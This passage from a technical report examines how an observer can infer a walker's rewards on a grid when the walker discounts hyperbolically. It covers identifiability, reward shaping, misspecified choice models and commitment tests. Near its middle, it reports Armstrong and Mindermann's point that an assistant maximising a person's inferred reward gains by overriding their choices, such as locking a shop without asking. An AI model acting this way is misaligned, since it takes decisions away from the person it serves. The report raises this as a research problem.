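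In the plot for an agent with a true rate of 0.4, the posterior is concentrated on 0.4 and 0.6 after a few dozen steps, because agents with these rates often act alike. The program identifies 0.4 only after more episodes. An observer who stopped early and reported the average would have named 0.5, a rate that the evidence had already made unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the inferred rates to a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant learned to leave agents with rates up to 0.3 mostly alone, to give more reminders at intermediate rates, and to rely more on direct advice at 0.9 and above, where the agent would soon forget a reminder.

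An error of 0.0087 is very small on a list with steps of 0.1, but several features of the test make it easier than inferring Alice's preferences. The true rate was always on the list. The observer knew the maze, the kind of memory loss and the policy for each rate. The observer also knew what the agent wanted, so the study inferred only one unknown limitation, while Evans and colleagues try to infer the limitation and the goal together. All the agents were simulated, and Zhu and colleagues say that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents.

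With real people there is no true parameter to compare with, so researchers need indirect checks. Jacob and colleagues found that inferred planning budgets correlated with separate measures of players' skill and task difficulty. Such correlations suggest that the parameter measures something real about the person, although they can't show that the utilities inferred with it are correct.

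## Finding what the paths cannot settle

More walks remove only some of an observer's uncertainty. In the running grid with the donut worth 10, k = 1 and α = 10, a naive agent outside D2 goes in 88 per cent of the time if the cafe is worth 24, and 99.8 per cent of the time if it is worth 22. An observer can't tell these two agents apart from ten visits to the junction, but can from a thousand. Without noise, both agents go in every time, so the observer learns from the first walk that V lies between 18 and 25 and learns nothing more from the next thousand.

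A reward function is identifiable if unlimited observations would single it out. Softmax noise helps identify it, because the frequency of an agent's mistakes shows how close its options are in value.

Some ambiguity is harmless. If every reward doubles and α halves, the agent makes the same choices because only the units have changed. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability. They contrast it with experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards differ in more than units but lead to the same behavior in the agent's situation.

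They also treat adding a constant to every reward as harmless. That holds for their agents, which collect rewards forever, but it fails on a grid where walks end at different times. Adding 100 to the reward for every meal on the running grid makes D1 worth 110/5 = 22 from the start and the cafe only 124/9 ≈ 13.8, so an agent that previously headed for the cafe now goes to D1.

### Potential shaping in a corridor

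Potential shaping changes the rewards on a map without changing what an agent does there. For example, a corridor has three cells, with a cafe beyond the third. In each cell the agent can walk on or leave by a side door, which ends the episode. Each move can carry a reward, but in the original version the only reward is 12 for entering the cafe.

| Move | Original | Shaped, exponential (γ = 1/2) | Shaped, naive hyperbolic (k = 1) |
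|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cell 3 to the cafe | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Out of cell 3 by the door | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Out of cell 1 or 2 by the door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exponential discounter with γ = 1/2 behaves identically under the first two columns. In cell 1, walking on is worth 12/4 = 3 under the original rewards and 3/2 + 6/4 = 3 under the shaped ones. In cell 3, shaping lowers the value of both options by 6, so the gap between them is still 12. Yet an agent with the original rewards cares only about the cafe, while one with the shaped rewards also enjoys entering cell 3 and hates leaving by its door.

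Ng, Harada and Russell gave the general recipe in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for the end of the episode, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the loss is γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. In the corridor, Φ is 6 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere.

The corridor has three cells with two moves each, so it has six rewards. The observer sees only one probability per cell, so three degrees of freedom remain. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove the general version for exponential discounters who receive an entropy bonus. Whatever value one assigns to each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The policy alone therefore leaves one free number per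 state.

### Shaping for hyperbolic discounters

Under hyperbolic discounting, the gain and loss no longer cancel at every distance. From cell 2, the agent gains 3 now and loses 6 one step later, which is discounted to 3, so the two cancel. From cell 1, the gain is worth 3/2 = 1.5 and the loss 6/3 = 2. The last column adds the missing 0.5 on the first move. In a longer corridor, each earlier move would need its own correction.

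Skalse and Abate therefore define shaping by its effect. Two rewards differ by naive potential shaping if, for some Φ,

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) for every state s and action a,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the action values that a naive agent computes from each reward. Sophisticated potential shaping is the same condition with a sophisticated agent's action values. In an episodic problem, a suitable second reward exists for every Φ, and one can build it by working backwards from the end, as in the table. Softmax choice depends only on differences between action values, so unlimited observation of a naive agent determines its reward up to naive shaping and no further. The same holds for sophisticated agents and their kind of shaping. Skalse and Abate leave the exact result for resolute agents open, because those agents' choices can depend on the time.

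This matters when someone uses the recovered reward for a different kind of agent, such as a patient assistant acting on the person's behalf. Suppose the door in cell 1 leads to a biscuit worth 3.2. The naive agent values walking on at 4 under both the original rewards and those in the last column, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which are right. An exponential discounter with γ = 1/2 values walking on at 3 under the original rewards, so it takes the biscuit, but at 3.5 under the last column, so it walks on.

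Skalse and Abate prove that this trouble is general. Write f_d(R) for the softmax policy of an agent with discount function d and reward R. If d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1), then on any non-trivial episodic map, every reward R₁ has a partner R₂ such that

f_{d₁}(R₁) = f_{d₁}(R₂) but f_{d₂}(R₁) ≠ f_{d₂}(R₂).

A map is non-trivial if, in at least one state, the agent's action affects its chance of reaching some non-terminal state on the next step. If the map is non-trivial and d₁(1) differs from γ, R₁ has a partner whose optimal policy under exponential discounting with γ differs from R₁'s. This holds whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. For discount functions that agree on the first step and differ later, such as those in the corridor, a companion theorem guarantees only that the problem arises on some map.

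### When only the shops carry reward

The proof for arbitrary maps adds reward to moves into and out of an ordinary cell. A designer who knows that only terminal cells carry reward can rule out such rewards. The rest of this subsection is this report's own analysis of how much ambiguity remains.

Suppose a naive agent with k = 1 walks the running grid and can't turn back. Let each donut shop be worth u and the cafe V. With unlimited walks, an observer can learn the exact odds at each choice. At the junction, the logarithm of the odds of entering D2 is α(u/2 − V/5). This equals 0.2α both when a donut is worth 10 and the cafe 24, and when a donut is worth 2 and the cafe 4. An observer who saw only the junction could not tell these pairs apart, yet an exponential discounter with γ = 0.77 would walk on to the cafe under the first pair and enter D2 under the second. The ambiguity at a single fork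 therefore remains even when only the shops give rewards.

The choice at the start resolves this, because the log-odds of going left over right there are α(u/5 − V/11), which is negative for the first pair and positive for the second. If α and k are known, the two equations determine u and V. Otherwise, the odds of going up supply a third equation. For an agent with u = 10 and V = 24, k = 1 is the only positive solution to the three equations, which also give the ratio of V to u. Only the overall scale remains unknown, and it doesn't affect which policy is best.

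All of this assumes that the two donuts are equally good. If they can differ, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 can match the naive agent's odds exactly at both places. With α = 1, it does so if D1's donut is worth 2.02, D2's is worth 3.37 and the cafe is worth 4.32. No number of walks from (0, 0) will then distinguish the naive agent, which is tempted, from the discounter, which likes D2's donuts more than D1's.

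Starting walks from new cells helps tell the agents apart, but slowly. From (0, 2), the naive agent goes up rather than down with odds of 7.4 to 1, against 4 to 1 for the exponential discounter. But another exponential discounter, with γ near 0.61 and different rewards, matches the naive agent from this cell too. Walks from (0, 6) would distinguish these two, since this discounter heads for the cafe with odds of about 190,000 to 1 and the naive agent with odds of 245 to 1, but detecting that difference takes hundreds of walks. It takes far less effort to make the donuts identical and tell the walker so.

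### Evidence from several maps

Changing the starting cell is a limited version of a more powerful method, watching the same agent on different maps. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent that always walks to a cell x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a cell y that lies on a shortest route to x. Moving the walls shows which is true, and a further map shows that the agent prefers y to x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

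An experimenter who can arrange any transitions needs few maps. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between many pairs of states at once, halving the candidates for best state with each map. They find the worst state the same way. Then they have the agent choose between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of maps grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

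When the experimenter can change only the walls, the method is less tidy, but using a single map still gives poor estimates. Amin and Singh simulated ten-by-ten mazes in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best of their single-maze methods had an error above 5 in its worst-estimated cell.

Their agents choose optimally. For entropy-regularised agents, whose choices are noisy, Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The environments can differ in their transitions or in the agent's discount rate, as long as the difference separates present rewards from the value of future states. In the corridor, raising γ from 1/2 to 0.9 does this. Walking on from cell 1 is then worth 9.72 under the original rewards and 7.56 under the rewards shaped for γ = 1/2. But nobody can raise a real person's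 γ, and two people with different discount rates seldom have identical tastes, so changing the map is more practical.

A time limit can also serve the purpose of a second map, because the agent chooses differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes in behavior identify the rewards for ordinary moves up to a constant, if those rewards don't change with time and the observer knows the terminal rewards. In the running grid, the observer instead knows that ordinary moves give no reward and wants to find the terminal rewards.

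Observing a person in more environments can't reveal all of their tastes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the problem contains exogenous variables, which are parts of the state that the agent can't influence. If Alice enjoys sunshine equally wherever she eats, none of her walks will show it. A reward that leaves out the weather is often still good enough for planning her route.

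### Preferences and biases

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions, or has had a short list of possibilities. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who has neither. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

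Every reward function passes this test, because some planner turns it into π. The naive agent that ends at D2 has at least these explanations:

- It is a naive hyperbolic discounter that values the cafe at 24 and the donut at 10.
- It wants nothing, and its planner returns this policy whatever the reward.
- It gets a reward of 1 for each action that the policy prescribes, and greedily takes whatever pays best at once.
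- It values the cafe at −24 and the donut at −10, and plans as a naive hyperbolic discounter would if its aim were to get the least it could.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Running p on R yields π, so a program for any pair is nearly a program for the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second and third explanations need only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The last one adds two minus signs to the first, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite either. Counting the program's running time as well doesn't solve the problem.

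The argument so far depends on the programming language being a reasonable one, since a contrived language could give the true explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for real people, the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record the strength of every bias in every situation. They offer qualitative evidence, such as disagreement between and within cultures about what is rational, but don't claim a proof. The conjecture is less plausible for a toy agent, whose shortest description may well be the few lines that its designer wrote, though even then the true explanation is only as simple as its rivals.

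Watching the agent on more maps doesn't help, since each of these planners can be extended to new maps. Knowing that only shops carry reward rules out the greedy explanation, which needs a reward for every step, but it doesn't rule out an agent that wants nothing or one that aims for the worst outcome.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inference is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person made mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues make a strong one when they include only agents who try to get what they value, with some noise and some impatience. The agent that aims for the worst then has zero prior probability, and the inference works. The theorem is no objection to using such a list of agents, but it means that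 the walks can't justify the list.

Evidence from inside the agent can also help resolve the ambiguity. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are good, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his manner that he will win. Her call is the same in both cases, but the program that produced it would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. Telling the two programs apart requires knowing what their variables stand for, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

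What people say about themselves is useful evidence, but it is also behaviour, so a planner that returns a fixed policy can produce Fred's talk of quitting as easily as his smoking. To learn from what people say, the observer has to assume that they are roughly right about what they want. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

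### Other reasons to end up at D2

Given a sensible list of agents, the practical problem is to separate hyperbolic discounting from ordinary explanations of the same walk, each of which suggests a change to the grid.

A false belief is the easiest explanation to test. The walker may have wanted a donut all along and thought D1 was shut. A sign at the start listing the open shops would send this walker to D1, while the naive agent with V = 24 would still end at D2. Walking them past D1's window to show that it is open would be a poor test, because a hyperbolic discounter in the cell outside D1 would go in too.

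If walkers like variety, their choice of meal depends on what they ate before. To test for this, the designer can give some walkers a donut and others a vegetarian meal before starting them all at (0, 0). Walkers who like variety should choose donuts less often if they were given one first. The discounting agents on this grid have no memory of earlier meals, so they walk the same way in both groups.

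Increasing all the rewards proportionally makes an agent's mistakes less frequent. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 prefers the cafe but enters D2 by mistake on 34 per cent of its visits to the junction. If every reward doubles, each mistake forfeits more reward and the rate falls to 21 per cent. The naive agent with k = 1 and α = 10 enters D2 because it prefers the donut at that moment, so doubling the rewards raises its rate from 88 to 98 per cent.

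Imperfect foresight is harder to detect. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study an agent that is perfectly patient but can't see clearly what later rewards will be worth. It imagines a reward t steps away and gets a noisy signal s, whose noise has a variance proportional to t. It also has a prior with mean m for what such rewards are usually worth. Bayes' rule gives the estimate

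m + (s − m)/(1 + kt),

where k is the variance of the noise for one step divided by the variance of the prior. If m = 0, the average estimate of a reward u is u/(1 + kt), exactly the hyperbolic value. The agent doesn't care less about distant rewards. It trusts its picture of them less, and so moves its estimate towards the average.

On the running grid with m = 0 and k = 1, this agent's average estimates equal the values the naive agent computes. With those estimates, it sets out for the cafe, then finds the donut slightly better at the junction. The resemblance weakens as m rises, because the distant cafe then looks ordinary instead of nearly worthless. The average estimates produce a reversal only if V lies between 18 − 0.8m and 25 − 1.5m. This band is 7 wide at m = 0 and vanishes at m = 10. For V = 24, m must be below 0.67. An observer who knows what the walker expects of an average meal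 can therefore sometimes rule out this explanation.

Otherwise, the designer can improve the walker's foresight. Gabaix and Laibson predict less apparent discounting in people who have more experience of the choice or more time to think about it. Letting walkers try both meals several times, or giving them a long pause at the junction, should send more of them to the cafe if poor foresight was the cause, whereas walkers who prefer immediate pleasure should keep going into D2. Gabaix and Laibson cite monkeys that appeared to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract task on a screen but hardly at all in a foraging version with the same timing.

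### Offering a way to commit

The classic test of whether an agent expects to give in is to offer it a lock on D2 at the start, in exchange for a small loss of reward. At V = 24, the sophisticated agent would accept and the naive agent would refuse. The agent with imperfect foresight would also refuse, because it expects to know more when it reaches the junction and wants to be free to choose then.

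Buying the lock shows that the agent foresees making a choice it doesn't want to make, but that choice need not come from discounting. If the noisy exponential discounter described above knows about its own mistakes, it loses about 1.5 in expected value from having D2 open, so it should buy the lock too. Doubling the rewards would distinguish it from an agent that buys the lock because of how it discounts.

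Refusing the lock is even less informative, since naive, consistent and short-sighted agents all refuse. This limits what we can learn from real offers of commitment. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, cites field studies in which only 28 and 35 per cent of people took up a free commitment device.

Freeman's own test needs no price and no knowledge of the person's preferences. It applies to someone who must do a task exactly once, and it compares what they do before and after they get an extra option that they don't use. For a consistent person, an unused option makes no difference. A naive person may finish later because of it, and a sophisticated one earlier. The running grid reproduces both patterns if the detour is closed and V = 20:

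| Open shops | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2 | D1 | D1 |
| D1 and the cafe | Cafe | Cafe |
| D1, D2 and the cafe | D2 | D1 |

Opening the cafe makes the naive agent go up the corridor and eat after five steps instead of four, but it does not eat at the cafe. Opening D2 makes the sophisticated agent give up on the cafe and eat after four steps instead of eight, but it does not eat at D2.

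The detour has to stay closed because Freeman assumes that finishing the task is the only way to bind one's later self, and taking the detour is another way. At V = 24 with the detour open, opening D2 makes the sophisticated agent reach the cafe after ten steps instead of eight, so Freeman's rule would wrongly classify it as naive.

### Whose preferences count

Suppose the observer knows that Alice is naive, with k = 1, a donut worth 10 and a cafe worth 24. She wants the cafe at the start and the donut at the junction, so an assistant who wants to help her still has to decide which preference to serve.

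Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, examines the question with an agent that has two kinds of reward. The agent discounts both exponentially, but it discounts the short-term kind (such as food) faster and restarts the calculation at every step. One remedy is to freeze the agent's current preferences. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to the post, thinks this is correct by definition, because an agent designing its successor would give the successor its own current goals.

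Armstrong points out that freezing would in effect make the agent give up one of its pleasures for good. If the long-term reward keeps 95 per cent of its weight per step and the short-term one keeps 50 per cent, then after ten steps the ratio of short-term to long-term weight is less than 0.2 per cent of its initial value. Kosoy's argument also leaves open which moment is "now". Alice goes to the cafe if her preferences are frozen at her front door, but gets the donut if they are frozen at the junction.

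One could instead make both rewards fade at the same rate. This removes the inconsistency, but it gives the short-term reward far more weight in long-range plans than the agent did. Armstrong's third option is to look at how people see themselves. Someone who regards donuts as a sin may want to be rid of the craving, while someone who regards them as a harmless quirk may want about as many as before, with less wasted walking. An assistant would then aim for the mix of outcomes that fits the person's view of themselves.

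Evans and colleagues take another view when they say that Alice prefers the cafe, since they compare the utilities before any discounting. This differs from siding with her earlier self, because at V = 15 the cafe is worth more than the donut, but Alice goes to D1 from the start and never wants to do otherwise. Ignoring her discounting would mean overruling her at every point on the map. Gabaix and Laibson's theory offers a justification for this in some cases. If people neglect the future only because they see it poorly, their apparent impatience has no moral weight, and better information would remove it. That justification does not apply if Alice sees the cafe perfectly well and still cares more about the next few minutes.

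There is also a case for favoring the preference of the self at the junction, since she will eat the donut or go without. Treating her choice as a lapse assumes that plans made at a distance are wiser, but they can also be merely detached. However, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail.

An assistant that settles on one answer and pursues it creates a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, if a person is less than fully rational, a machine that maximises their inferred reward gains by overriding their choices, and that their formalism has no notion of self-determination that would count against doing so. Such a machine might lock D2 without asking. A sophisticated Alice would have given something up to have that lock, but the naive Alice who sets out for the cafe sees no need for it.

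## Testing what a wrong model of choice does

An observer must assume a model of choice to infer preferences from walks, and that model may be wrong. Researchers measure the resulting error with a variant of parameter recovery, in which they simulate an agent's behaviour with one model of choice and infer its rewards with another. This test is hard to run on real people. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that experimenters would first need to know what their subjects truly want, and that finding this out requires the same assumptions about bias that are being tested.

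### Two measures of the damage

On the running grid with k = 1, α = 10, a donut worth 10 and a cafe worth 24, the naive agent ends about 87 per cent of its walks at D2. If the observer assumes that the agent doesn't discount and only makes softmax errors, with α = 1, the best-fitting value for the cafe after unlimited walks from the start is 7.6. The observer therefore concludes that the agent prefers donuts.

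The reward error is the distance between the inferred and the true rewards, here 24 − 7.6 = 16.4. The behaviour loss is what the walker loses when someone acts on the inferred rewards. A helper who fetches one meal would bring a donut worth 10 instead of a cafe meal worth 24, a loss of 14. (This scores the walker by undiscounted utilities, as Evans and colleagues do.)

The reward error and the loss can change independently. If the observer assumes α = 10, the estimate for the cafe rises to 9.76 and the reward error falls to 14.2, but the helper still brings a donut and the loss is still 14. If the observer instead put the cafe at 100, the reward error would be 76 but the loss would be zero, because the helper only needs to know which meal has the higher reward.

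A small reward error can't cause a large loss here, because each walk ends with a single meal. If every inferred value is within 1 of the truth, the meal that looks best is at most 2 worse than the meal that is best. This bound doesn't hold where rewards add up over many steps. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure only the reward error, because people infer rewards to use them in new environments, and in some of them a small error can cause a large loss.

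In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, the two measures, similarity and return, rank the same drivers differently. The drivers plan 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and a standard algorithm estimates what they value. A similarity of 1 means the estimate points in exactly the same direction as the drivers' true values, and the return is the true reward a car earns by following the estimate.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Similarity of estimate to true reward | Normalised return |
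|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most accurate estimate comes from the driver with the shortest horizon, but the car earns the highest return with the estimate from the driver with the middle horizon. The difference in return is small and is given without a margin of error, so it shows only that the estimates can rank differently by return than by accuracy.

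### Treating temptation as taste

The observer on the running grid mistook a temptation for a preference. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, studied the same mistake with a different account of temptation. In the paper's dual-system model, behaviour comes from a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2, each with its own rewards and discount factor. A donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. The agent maximises system 2's reward minus a control cost, which is ψ times what system 1 gives up.

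When both snacks are immediately available, the donut yields −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the agent takes the kale only if ψ is at most 2. If both snacks are t steps away, system 1's steeper discounting shrinks the control cost faster than the benefit, and the limit on ψ rises to 2(γ₂/γ₁)ᵗ. Peysakhovich's grid uses γ₁ = 0.6, γ₂ = 0.99 and ψ = 5, so the limit is 2 for an immediate choice, 3.3 one step ahead and 5.4 two steps ahead. From two steps away, the agent therefore plans to eat the kale, but it takes the donut once it is within reach, even though both of its systems discount exponentially.

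On the grid, either snack ends the episode. From the far corner, the agent walks around the donut to the kale, but if it starts close to the donut, it eats the donut. Peysakhovich departs from the usual meanings of "naive" and "sophisticated" by using them to describe what system 1 expects. A naive system 1 expects its own preferences to determine every action from the next step on, so passing near the donut repeatedly incurs control costs, and the agent keeps well away from it. With a sophisticated system 1, which expects the compromise, the agent passes one step from the donut.

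Peysakhovich generated 50 noisy walks from each kind of agent, starting from any cell without a snack, and gave the observer the true discount factors. An observer who assumed a rational agent inferred that both kinds of agent liked donuts, because a rational agent that disliked them could have walked away. An observer with the correct dual-system model inferred that only system 1 liked them. An observer who mistook naive agents for sophisticated ones still recovered the right order of preferences, but one who mistook sophisticated agents for naive ones did not.

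A designer who trusted the rational model would expect the agent to prefer a donut to nothing, but giving it one would lower system 2's reward from 0 to −1. Peysakhovich bases the argument for this harm on the inferred rewards and does not simulate the designer's help. Peysakhovich also assumes that system 2's reward is the agent's true interest, which settles by definition whose preferences count, whereas hyperbolic models leave that question open.

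Observing more behaviour can at first make such an error worse. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, consider a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. An observer who assumes rational choice with random noise is very confident by day six that the task matters less to her than the effort. When she finishes it, the observer's estimate of how much the task matters to her returns to roughly where it began, because the only explanation left is that she chooses very noisily. An observer who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

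An observer with a wrong model of how an agent chooses can end up with worse beliefs about the agent's rewards than if it had never watched. Chan and colleagues score an observer by log loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true rewards. Before watching Fred the smoker, an observer with two equally likely hypotheses has a log loss of 0.69. After ten days of smoking, an observer who treats his lapses as noise gives the truth odds of 1 to 22,000, a log loss of 10. In the simulations too, observers who assumed noisy rationality could do worse with biased agents than observers who kept their prior. In one grid example, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead walks to the nearer reward because it can't see the other. An observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearer reward must be nearly as good as the farther one.

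### Learning the bias from data

One way to avoid the harm of assuming the wrong bias is to assume none and let a neural network learn how the person plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this on random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. The demonstrators were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, or either overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, each with and without softmax noise.

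Learning the planner and the rewards together requires some assumptions, since any reward fits any behaviour under some planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar grids, and tested two versions of their method, each with a further assumption. The first version learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. The second had no known rewards, but started with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted it to fit 8,000 observed policies.

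Each score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earns when it optimises the inferred reward. The last column uses an exact model of an optimal agent in place of the neural network.

| Demonstrator | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact model of an optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
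| Sophisticated | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Noisy naive | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

When the same kind of network did all the planning, learning the demonstrator's bias worked better than assuming a model of choice. Networks that assumed an optimal demonstrator averaged 67.0 per cent, and those that assumed a noisily rational one averaged 79.7 per cent. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's planning errors outweighed this gain, since the exact model reached 98.1 per cent with an optimal demonstrator. Their full results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy hyperbolic discounters, the exact model obtained less than half of the maximum reward, and over all twelve demonstrators it did worse than either learned planner.

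The model of an optimal agent may do so well on the noiseless naive demonstrators because the rewards on these grids are not terminal. An agent can stand on the best square and collect its reward at every step. Shah and colleagues suggest that the observer therefore needs little more than the location of that square, which a demonstrator reveals by ending up there. A wrong model does more harm on the running grid, because a naive walker with V = 24 usually ends at the worse meal.

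The study also compared how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. High accuracy did not indicate that the inferred rewards were right. For noiseless naive demonstrators, a network trained without the optimal starting point predicted 71 per cent of moves, the best of any method, but its inferred rewards earned 2.6 per cent of the maximum. The exact model predicted only 25 per cent of moves, but its inferred rewards earned 96 per cent. Low accuracy is partly harmless because several moves are often equally good.

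Steinhardt and Evans give a reason to expect this for long plans. In their example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the person plans may do worse. Choosing the model that predicts best would then mean choosing the one with the wrong reward.

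### Biased walks can reveal more

An observer with the correct model may learn more from a biased agent than from an ideal one. Suppose again that V is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 30, and that the observer knows the walker's type. A patient agent walks to the cafe at every V, so its walk carries no information about how much it likes the cafe. A naive agent with k = 1 goes to D1, D2 or the cafe, depending on V, and its walk carries 1.56 bits. A sophisticated agent's walk carries 1.35 bits.

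Chan and colleagues found the same effect in random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and on a 5 × 5 grid with two rewards and some holes that carry a penalty of 10. In one grid example, a rational agent detours around a hole to a reward of 4 whether the nearer reward is 1 or 0. An agent that looks five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is 1 but not if it is 0, so an observer can infer the nearer reward from the agent's path. In the random problems, for every kind of bias they tried except one, the observer inferred the rewards better from the biased agent than from a rational one at at least one strength of the bias.

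In the driving simulation, the driver had one of four possible reward settings, so an observer who knew nothing else would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The observer learned almost nothing from watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, which reduced the loss only to 1.383. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it to 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four settings to two. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward, while a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake.

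This result compares full rationality with each bias at its most informative strength, and nothing suggests that real people's biases have those strengths. The observer also needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it, but Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model is often enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. In many cases the observer only had to assume the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. An observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness still did better than one who assumed neither.

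### How wrong the model can be

A year later, Hong and colleagues asked whether the reward error shrinks steadily as the model of choice improves. They measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is 0 when the two are identical.

The paper's first theorem shows that for any assumed model and any finite set of observations with continuous actions, a person can behave arbitrarily close to the model and still have a true reward far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half of the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that the observer happened to see, which is unlikely to occur by chance. The theorem also doesn't cover a grid with four moves, because the actions there aren't continuous.

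The second theorem gives a guarantee under an extra assumption:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average runs over the states the person actually visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes, and it must be positive for every action at every reward considered. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a reward grows must not become more likely again as the reward grows further.

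The sophisticated agent on the running grid breaks this condition. Suppose it chooses by softmax with α = 10, using values calculated as if it will make no mistakes. It then goes up the corridor 3 per cent of the time at V = 20, but only 0.2 per cent just below V = 25, because the detour has become more attractive. Just above V = 25, where the agent expects to resist D2, it goes up 99 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such agents, though inference may still work for them.

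Even where the condition holds, c can be tiny. At the junction, a naive agent with α = 10 and V = 40 would choose to enter D2 about once in ten trillion visits. Suppose it also enters by mistake once in a thousand visits. An observer whose model doesn't allow for mistakes would infer that the donut is nearly as attractive as the cafe's meal, and would estimate V at 28.5. A divergence of about 0.02 therefore produces a squared reward error of 133. The behaviour loss is zero, because a helper relying on this estimate would still fetch the cafe's meal.

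In grid-world simulations, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of the demonstrator's choices went with small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The three grids had lava, a waypoint worth 1 and a goal worth an unknown amount above 1, and 30 per cent of moves went astray. The demonstrators either underestimated that risk or discounted future rewards too steeply. The pattern also held in a lunar landing game, including a version in which a program learned to imitate ten people and then served as the true demonstrator. These people tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, so the test concerns false beliefs about physics, not changes of mind.

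Hong and colleagues also assumed that the right model would identify the reward uniquely. Skalse and Abate later proved that it doesn't if the observer may place rewards anywhere.

*When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies when a wrong model of someone's choices is good enough for helping them, without inferring their rewards. It simulates a hyperbolic discounter who moves towards a goal, such as doing physiotherapy, with a smaller reward closer by. A program can briefly make the person more far-sighted, for instance by reminding them of a sport they want to play again. The program needs to predict when the person will settle for the smaller reward, and missing such a moment is worse than giving an unnecessary reminder.

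Moore and colleagues prove that a program which models the person as an exponential discounter with γ = 1/(1 + k) always gives a reminder when one is needed. The first step of delay multiplies the value of a hyperbolic discounter's reward by 1/(1 + k), and each later step reduces it by a smaller proportion. An exponential discounter who applies that factor at every step is therefore always at least as impatient. The proof assumes that moves always succeed, steps carry no penalty, the person makes no random errors, and the program's model treats a reminder as removing impatience completely.

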